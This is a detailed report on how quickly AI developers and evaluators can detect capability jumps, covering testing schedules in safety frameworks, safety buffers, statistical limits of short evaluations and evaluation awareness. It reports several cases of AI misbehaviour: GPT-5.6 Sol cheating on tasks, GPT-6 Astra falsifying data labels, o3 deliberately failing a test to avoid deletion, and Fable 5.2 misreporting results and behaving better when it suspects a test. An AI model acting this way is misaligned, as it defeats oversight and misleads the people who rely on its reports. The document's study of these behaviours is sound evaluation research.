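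This had happened once before in the series. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Those results gave good reason to expect that models would eventually solve its successor, though perhaps not within eight months.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A model's loss changes more smoothly than its score on a puzzle. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

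In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In nine months at the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old one:

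0.156 × 0.75 years = 0.117; 0.117 ÷ 0.022 per year ≈ 5.3 years

A model on the new line in November is about 55 months ahead of the old trend, not counting the nine months. But on Epoch AI's general index, the best models of spring 2026 were less than two months ahead.

The two measures also gave different results for 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The measures differed because loss reflects only pretraining, and much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. An evaluator who tracked only loss would have missed the jump from reasoning models.

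*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's curve in December.

The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve may partly reflect the company catching up with its own earlier trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate of improvement should slow again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

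METR has offered another hypothesis for why loss broke its trend and the capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news report. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, so a model could be much better at predicting the next token without being much better at long tasks.

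OpenAI could see that capabilities were improving faster while it was training the models. Everyone else learned of the change nine months after it began, and by then OpenAI had released several models from this period of faster improvement.

### How forecasts fared

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

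Todd's predictions were among the bolder ones, but they were still too low. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Company leaders may have done better because they could see models that were not yet public. They also benefit from sounding optimistic, and optimists look well informed when progress is unusually fast, as it was during the 18 months that Todd reviewed. The same people might rank differently in a slower period.

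A straight line that Epoch AI fitted afterward closely matches the growth in reasoning models' general ability. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models on its index, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was more than 2.2 points from that line, which is less than two months of progress. But someone extending the old line in September 2024 would have been 16 months behind by December.

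Forecasting which specific abilities will appear is harder. GPT-4's loss could be predicted from tiny models, but a forecast of loss does not show when a model will be able to attack a defended network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A safety buffer based on the general trend could therefore be wide enough for most abilities but too narrow for one dangerous one, as with Mythos Preview.

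### Sorting the cases

The table sorts what people knew about each case by when they knew it. A dash means that there is no published evidence.

| Case | Predicted | Caught before release | Caught after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Loss and some programming results, by OpenAI | Exam results, by OpenAI | – |
| o1 | – | Better reasoning, by OpenAI; METR's result depended on the harness | Faster trend, by Epoch AI, more than a year later |
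| o3 | – | Better reasoning; OpenAI announced it 117 days early | Faster trend, as for o1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | Cyber ability, by Anthropic | Size of the jump, by Epoch AI, 65 days later |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Critical cyber ability, by OpenAI | Success on Zero Energy, made public in December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | A harder test than The Last Ones would be needed, by AISI, but not so soon | Success on Zero Energy, by AISI, four days before launch | The same result, made public two weeks after launch |
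| ARC-AGI-3 | – | Unclear; ARC Prize verified the score in the month of launch | Unclear |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | – | Lower loss, by OpenAI | Seven times faster decline, by METR, nine months after it began |

Companies advertise large gains at launch, so the famous jumps are mostly ones that the developer had already measured. This is partly why the middle column is so full. A jump would not appear in the table if nobody tested for the ability, or if the company never released or discussed the model. The table therefore probably overstates how reliably developers catch jumps.

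The list has the opposite bias on how often jumps happen. It leaves out the many releases that landed close to the trend, including most of the 13 reasoning models that set records. With enough tests, some will also show a jump by luck. If each of fifteen independent benchmarks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 54% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A fairer count would choose the tests and the size of a notable jump in advance, then record every frontier release, including those without a jump. Such a count is becoming more difficult. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. As more models reach the top of the existing tests, more jumps could go unrecorded.

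## How often must a developer test to catch a jump?

A developer can catch a jump before release only if something prompts it to test the model in time. Safety frameworks have used four triggers: a set number of months has passed, training compute has grown by a set multiple, a release is approaching, or quick measurements suggest that a model has become more capable. Testing on a schedule works even when nobody suspects a jump, but an entire jump can happen between two tests. Compute triggers adjust to how fast a developer is scaling up but miss gains from other sources. Release triggers miss models that the developer doesn't release, and measurement triggers work only if someone is already measuring the right capability.

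### The first schedules

The leading companies' first frameworks mostly scheduled tests by effective compute and elapsed time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. For example, tripling both the computing power and the efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from post-training. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

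Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, effective compute reaches a multiple m after

months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(9)

If progress becomes twice as fast, two years of growth happen in one, so yearly growth rises from 9-fold to 81-fold and the waiting time halves.

| Trigger | Months between tests at 9x a year | Months between tests at 81x a year |
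| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold increase (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Unlike a fixed calendar, compute triggers therefore make tests more frequent when progress speeds up. But in all four Anthropic and Google DeepMind cases above, the three-month limit would have come before the compute trigger.

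Anthropic found that limit hard to keep. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to keep repeating tests when they could have been improving them. The longer interval is sensible when progress is smooth, since a poor test every three months may miss an ability that a good one would find, but it also doubles the time a jump could go unnoticed.

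### Gains that need little compute

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the first systematic estimate of the capability gains that compute triggers miss. The paper surveys techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, writing better prompts, or having it produce several answers and picking the best. For each technique, it estimates how much extra training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount.

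Most of the techniques improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. So a single technique could improve a model by more than the fourfold increase that triggered new tests at Anthropic, while barely changing the amount of compute used.

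These estimates came from published benchmark results, not new experiments, and each technique helped with some tasks more than others. A technique that produces a fivefold gain in mathematics may produce none in biology, and the combined gain from several techniques is not simply the product of their separate gains.

Such gains have since become a main source of progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If so, a trigger based on raw compute would not have required new tests. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, said in an October 2025 update that recent gains had come mainly from training models to reason and giving them more computation while they answer, and less from making models larger.

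To include better methods in effective compute, a company has to estimate how much a new method improves performance, usually by testing the model. By then it is relying on a measured rise in ability rather than compute.

Some capability gains need no further training, as the UK institute's tests with larger token budgets showed. A model that passed its tests in January could be more dangerous in June with the same weights, because users have better tools or spend more on each task. To catch this, the developer has to test the old model again with the new tools and a larger budget.

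### The rules in late 2026

All three companies have dropped their fixed compute multiples. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and was still in force in early December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the dangers from Anthropic's models, the company's precautions, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

This schedule is for publishing reports, and the policy no longer sets a maximum time between rounds of tests. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report could be seven months out of date just before the next one comes out.

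To fill such gaps, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automating research. The 30-day deadline would apply to a jump in hacking ability only if the jump increased one of those risks.

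The deadline also depends on when the company makes its own judgement, not on when the model is first used. If today's rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had made this judgement on 24 February, when its staff began using the model, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published it.

OpenAI sets no fixed testing interval either. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, including important ones used only internally, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them train it further. Smaller updates count if they bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI can detect such gains only by testing, so this last trigger depends on tests the company already runs routinely.

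Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. For later versions, Google DeepMind checks for significant changes in capability when it finishes a round of post-training. It looks at the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run a light version of its tests for dangerous abilities. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

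The check after post-training solves much of the problem with compute triggers, because it catches improvements that took little compute as well as those that took a lot. But general benchmarks can miss a jump in one dangerous ability, such as Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity. The light tests for dangerous abilities matter more in such cases, but the framework makes them optional.

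### How large must the safety buffer be?

Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level in a test. Development continues until the next test, when the model sets off the alarm. Analysts then need time to interpret the results, and engineers need time to build safeguards. If abilities keep improving throughout and also jump once, the alarm has to be below the dangerous level by at least

buffer = speed × (test interval + analysis time + time to build safeguards) + largest expected jump

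The buffer and the jump are measured in months of progress at the ordinary rate. Speed is 1 at that rate and 2 when progress is twice as fast.

Three months between tests, one month for analysis and three months for safeguards are plausible values. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart, and it asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. The general release of Fable 5 with added safeguards came 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This was in addition to any time already planned, and Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

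| Case | Calculation | Buffer in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary progress | 1 × (3 + 1 + 3) + 0 | 7 |
| A seven-month jump | 1 × (3 + 1 + 3) + 7 | 14 |
| The same jump, and progress twice as fast | 2 × (3 + 1 + 3) + 7 | 21 |
| As above, with tests every six months | 2 × (6 + 1 + 3) + 7 | 27 |
| As above, with tests every month | 2 × (1 + 1 + 3) + 7 | 17 |
| Tests every three months, safeguards ready in advance | 2 × (3 + 1 + 0) + 7 | 15 |
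| Tests every three months, development stops after the test until safeguards are ready | 2 × 3 + 7 | 13 |

Testing every month instead of every three months reduces the buffer from 21 months to 17. Even constant testing would leave it at 15 months, because analysis and safeguards still take time and the jump is still possible. Building the safeguards in advance achieves the same reduction without extra tests.

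The largest expected jump is the hardest number to choose. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity ran up to 13 months, and using that figure would raise the buffer from 21 months to 27. The full o1 was 16 months ahead of the earlier trend in general ability, which would raise the buffer to 30 months. But 21 months could also be too long, because treating the full seven-month jump and a doubled speed as separate events may count some of the same progress twice. With a seven-month jump and dprkay's lower estimate of the later speed, 1.63 times the earlier one, the buffer is 18.4 months.

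Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which equals 9.8 months of growth if effective compute grows ninefold a year. That covers ordinary progress but not a seven-month jump. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It dropped the number because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

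A jump can also make the analysis take longer. Anthropic argues that a new model is safe partly because similar earlier models behaved well. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs. The update also gave less weight to experiments on models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, because those models were much weaker. Evaluators then need new evidence when they have the least time to collect it. If analysis takes two months instead of one, the 21-month buffer becomes 23.

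With a large buffer, the alarm will often go off for harmless models, and staff may stop taking it seriously. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 21-month buffer equals 24.5 points. If o3's score of 149 had been the dangerous level, the alarm would have had to go off at 124.5, below GPT-4o's score of 127.

Developers can avoid some of this burden if they accept a later release. A company needs no buffer against misuse by customers if it tests the finished model thoroughly and does not release it until the safeguards work. Waiting does not protect against theft of the model or harm during internal use, because those dangers begin as soon as the model exists.

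### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind puts an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. It tries to set the alert low enough to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers the alert, the company analyzes the model more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards.

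The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a Google DeepMind model that crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns help with cyberattacks, without reaching the level itself. The tests used eight challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and building attack tools.

Under this definition, the gap only has to cover the time until the next assessment. A model that falls just short of triggering the alert could reach the critical level by the next assessment, before Google DeepMind has done the analysis or built the safeguards. With the values above, that leaves four months uncovered at ordinary speed and eight at double speed, unless the company delays the release.

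Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". But a jump may use up the buffer before the rate of progress has visibly changed. With the first reasoning models, confirming the change took more than a year. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins, and that companies should specify safeguards in advance, because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Their argument also counts against waiting for a jump before testing more often. A company could instead start with a short interval between tests and lengthen it after several uneventful rounds.

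The framework also allows Google DeepMind to move an alert after it has gone off, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a practical way to handle false alarms, but it means the same company sets the alert, decides whether it was false and chooses the next setting.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate precautions at a lower level of ability than its critical levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment, but not cybersecurity, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview ten days earlier. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed cybersecurity only against critical levels.

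### How often the public gets an assessment

Governments and the public depend on a slower cycle of assessment. The first full *International AI Safety Report* was completed on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a separate note about it before publication in late January.

If a yearly report takes two months to publish after the writing ends, its information is fourteen months old just before the next edition. If progress runs at double speed, AI advances as much in those fourteen months as it ordinarily would in 28. The report's team decided that one edition a year was too slow and published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, but the first came more than eight months after the full report. A second full edition followed in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

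Companies' reports can appear sooner than the yearly international report. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and it published its analysis of Mythos Preview on the day of the model's restricted release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. These reports cover only one company, which also decides what to redact, whereas the international report can compare conflicting evidence from across the field. But a government that waited for the next international report, due in February 2027 if the schedule holds, would read about Mythos Preview ten months after the model's release.

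## What can evaluators learn in a few days?

In a few days, evaluators can run tests they have already built, find the more obvious dangers and check whether a model is clearly stronger than its predecessor. They usually cannot show that a dangerous behaviour is rare or find the upper limit of a strong model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. More staff and computing power would speed up some of this work, but other parts take a fixed time.

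### What money can speed up

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a model's time horizon typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect to the new model and fix technical faults, then choose and adjust a harness using a small set of practice tasks. Next they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. In theory these runs take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart. Reviewers then look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens.

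If an evaluation takes ten working days and the runs take one of them, unlimited computing power would save only that one day. Extra reviewers would probably save more, since they can read different runs at the same time.

Studies with human participants are harder to shorten. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. More participants would have made that estimate more precise, but each would still have needed eight hours. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien considers such studies strong evidence of real-world risk but hard to fit in before a release.

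| Work | What shortens it | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short automated tests | More computing power, higher usage limits | Fixing faults and checking scores |
| Reading runs for cheating | More reviewers, automated screening | Disputed cases |
| Studies with participants | Recruiting people beforehand | The hours each person works |
| Laboratory work | Preparing materials, running experiments side by side | Reactions and the growth of cells |
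| Building new tests | More builders | Trials and repairs; the UK institute's Zero Energy network took five months |
| Very long agent tasks | More runs at once | One full run; GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours |

Evaluators could test a model on a long agent task faster by running copies in parallel, each starting at a different stage. They would learn whether the model can do each stage, but not whether it can work through the whole task from beginning to end.

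### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model shows a dangerous behaviour with probability p in each run. The chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An evaluator who runs ten copies of a model at once, for 20 hours each, can complete 60 runs in five days. If the behaviour never appears, the upper bound on its rate is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 runs, or 25 days at the same pace.

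| Length of a run | Runs at once | Days | Completed runs | Upper bound if the behaviour never appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours | 10 | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| 20 hours | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5% |
| 20 hours | 10 | 25 | 300 | 1% |
| 20 hours | 50 | 5 | 300 | 1% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 5 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 42.6 hours | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15% |

Using fifty connections instead of ten would therefore improve this bound as much as 20 extra days would, so usage caps are as serious a limit as time.

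Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how easily evaluators can miss rare behavior in a small sample. Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, so an evaluator with 60 runs would have had a 90% chance of seeing no falsification. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would have required about 1,760 runs. A rate below 1% can still matter a great deal after release. If users give a model a million tasks a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 incidents a day.

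The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often are not. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. If a dangerous behaviour also depends mostly on the task, six attempts at each of ten tasks give little more information than ten independent runs, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 5%. An evaluator short of time should usually run many different tasks rather than repeat a few.

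Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small sample. A model that refuses a query once may still have a small probability p of giving a harmful answer on another try. The researchers measured p for each query and looked at how the highest value grew as they added queries. With each tenfold increase in queries, −ln(p) for the worst query shrinks by a roughly constant factor.

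For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has then multiplied −ln(p) by 0.8, from 11.5 to 9.2. If each of the next two tenfold increases does the same, −ln(p) falls to 5.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should get a harmful answer about once in 360 tries.

The researchers tested this method on older Claude models, using automatically written requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

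A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but it is much better than knowing only that 900 queries failed. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. It suits short answers, where evaluators can calculate the probability of a given reply directly. For a 20-hour agent task, they would have to estimate each probability by repeating the whole run.

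### Preparing before the model arrives

An evaluator who has already built a test suite can spend all the available time on the new model. Running the suite on earlier models beforehand exposes broken tasks and provides scores for comparison. When METR (2026) enlarged its time-horizon suite and moved it to different software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 earlier models. The new figures mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones. METR had old estimates for 33 models, but some of those models were no longer publicly available and others would have needed major changes to their harness. Evaluators who want baseline scores therefore have to collect them while the older models are available.

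A test suite prepared in advance can become too easy within months. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that the suite's estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-6 Astra also came close to solving a whole suite of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. As a result, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a wide range for Astra's horizon on these tasks, from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers had the suite ready, but it was suited to a much weaker model. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

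Even a task suite of the right difficulty measures a trend across models better than it measures one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

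### Quick tests and comparisons

A quick test can sometimes rule out a danger. If a model cannot complete a necessary step of an attack, it cannot carry out the whole attack unaided, and evaluators can skip the long tests. But they can trust the failure only if they tried hard to elicit the capability, and if the model succeeds, they still know little about whether it can complete the other steps.

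METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June was meant to give a quick upper limit of this kind but failed. The model solved some of the 38 tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR would have needed more hard tasks, already checked and ready to use, to find the model's limit. METR did find that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, concentrated on the wrong measures of success. Based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

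Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier, because evaluators do not have to find the limits of either one. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. Its main evidence was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, along with information from Anthropic. METR also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was less sure of this than of the comparison.

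Evaluators can detect smaller differences in a short window if they run the older model in advance. If they have time for 60 runs, split them equally between the two models, and both models succeed about half the time, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 35 percentage points. If they have already finished 60 runs of the older model, they can use all 60 new runs on the new model and have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 25 points. Either comparison can detect a large jump but could miss a moderate one.

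Developers can make much larger comparisons. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison could overstate the improvement in behaviour if Astra was better than Sol at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation of its alignment tests.

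### Automation and prediction

Models can do some of an evaluator's work, but they are still poor at inventing useful tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Evaluators who suddenly need a harder test therefore cannot yet rely on a model to design one in a few days.

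Automated attacks on safeguards have worked better. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's testers used its coding tool, Codex, to build the harness for their attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards. People found the weakness, then used automation to exploit it at scale. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts could make automated red-teaming more efficient by showing which attacking model should get more of the computing budget.

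Evaluators can also save time by predicting a model's scores before running the tests. OpenAI managed this for only some of GPT-4's abilities, and results from early checkpoints can be misleading, as they were for Mythos Preview.

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by Stanford University's AI measurement lab (AIMS), is testing a more general kind of prediction. Teams wrote programs that estimate the probability that an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system on it. The organisers grade each program by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a program that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. Submissions closed on 30 November 2026, and the organisers began their analysis the next day.

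Even a program that wins this contest may predict poorly after a jump, because it learns from the results of earlier systems. For now, predictions are most useful for deciding what to test when time is short. If a model scores far above the predicted score on a quick test, evaluators know which ability to examine first.

### Continuing after release

Evaluators can finish slower tests after the launch, as METR often does. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR can defend the estimate, but it has limited capacity and skips some models. In May 2026, METR still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 without estimates.

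The public version of a model is often a poor substitute for the version evaluators had before release. Charnock and colleagues note that its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits can keep samples too small. An evaluator who plans to continue testing after release therefore needs to keep access to the version without safeguards.

Public use also produces far more data than any test. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will almost never appear in a few days of testing, but a popular model may produce it every day, and the developer then has to notice it. O'Brien recommends stronger monitoring after release, and cites a report by the US standards agency NIST that found broad agreement that such monitoring is needed but few established methods for it.

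### GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, so more runs could not have narrowed the estimate much. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same type of harness.

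| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and each method has a clear flaw. Counting a run with cheating as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model, so the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

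Despite this uncertainty, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models on software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, so the conclusions depend mostly on the scores OpenAI supplied.

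### When a model cheats or suspects a test

Cheating is especially troublesome in a short evaluation because quick tests usually rely on automatic scoring. A program that checks only the final result cannot distinguish a legitimate solution from a shortcut, so people have to read the runs. Evaluators often cut this step first when time is short.

Even a person who reads the runs can be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first, because the model's account of its solution looked honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers the model reported differed from those in its code.

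A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results by hiding an ability or by behaving better than it would in ordinary use. O'Brien cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 hid an ability. The model took a chemistry test with a note saying developers would delete models with high scores. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted answers that would fail.

peralice measured the second effect by adding one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used an artificial task designed to tempt the model, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real work.

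A calculation with the same two percentages shows why a larger sample does not solve this problem. Imagine a model that cheats on 34% of tasks it takes to be real and 7% of tasks it recognises as tests, and that recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators would measure

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

After 10,000 runs, they would know this figure to within one percentage point, but it would still be far below the 34% that users would see. Extra runs reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to recognition.

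Short windows make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested, because evaluators have to reuse familiar formats instead of building realistic ones. They also leave little time to find out how much that recognition matters. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

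An evaluator with only a few days could at least copy peralice's method and run some tasks both with and without a sign that they are tests. A large difference between the two versions would show that the other results are unreliable. A small difference would be less informative, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot check for this with ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

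### What a rushed report should say

Readers of a rushed report need to know how much the evaluators had to leave out. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim a test supports, exactly which system they tested, how much computing power and time they allowed, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how they checked whether the model cheated or recognized that it was being tested. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, they should call the result a lower bound.

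The table applies this advice to an invented five-day evaluation.

| What to state | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| What the evaluators did not test | No studies with participants, no further training of the model, no runs longer than 20 hours |
| Checkpoint | Version of 3 May, without safeguards; the developer plans to release a later version |
| Strength of elicitation | One day spent adapting the harness; scores still rising at the largest token budget |
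| Result | No sign of the behaviour in 60 runs, six on each of ten tasks; upper bound of 5% if the runs are independent, about 26% if the behaviour depends entirely on the task |
| Checks | People read 20 of the 60 runs; the model mentioned a possible test in 12 of those |
| Confidence | Moderate that the model is stronger than its predecessor; low that the behaviour is rare in ordinary use |

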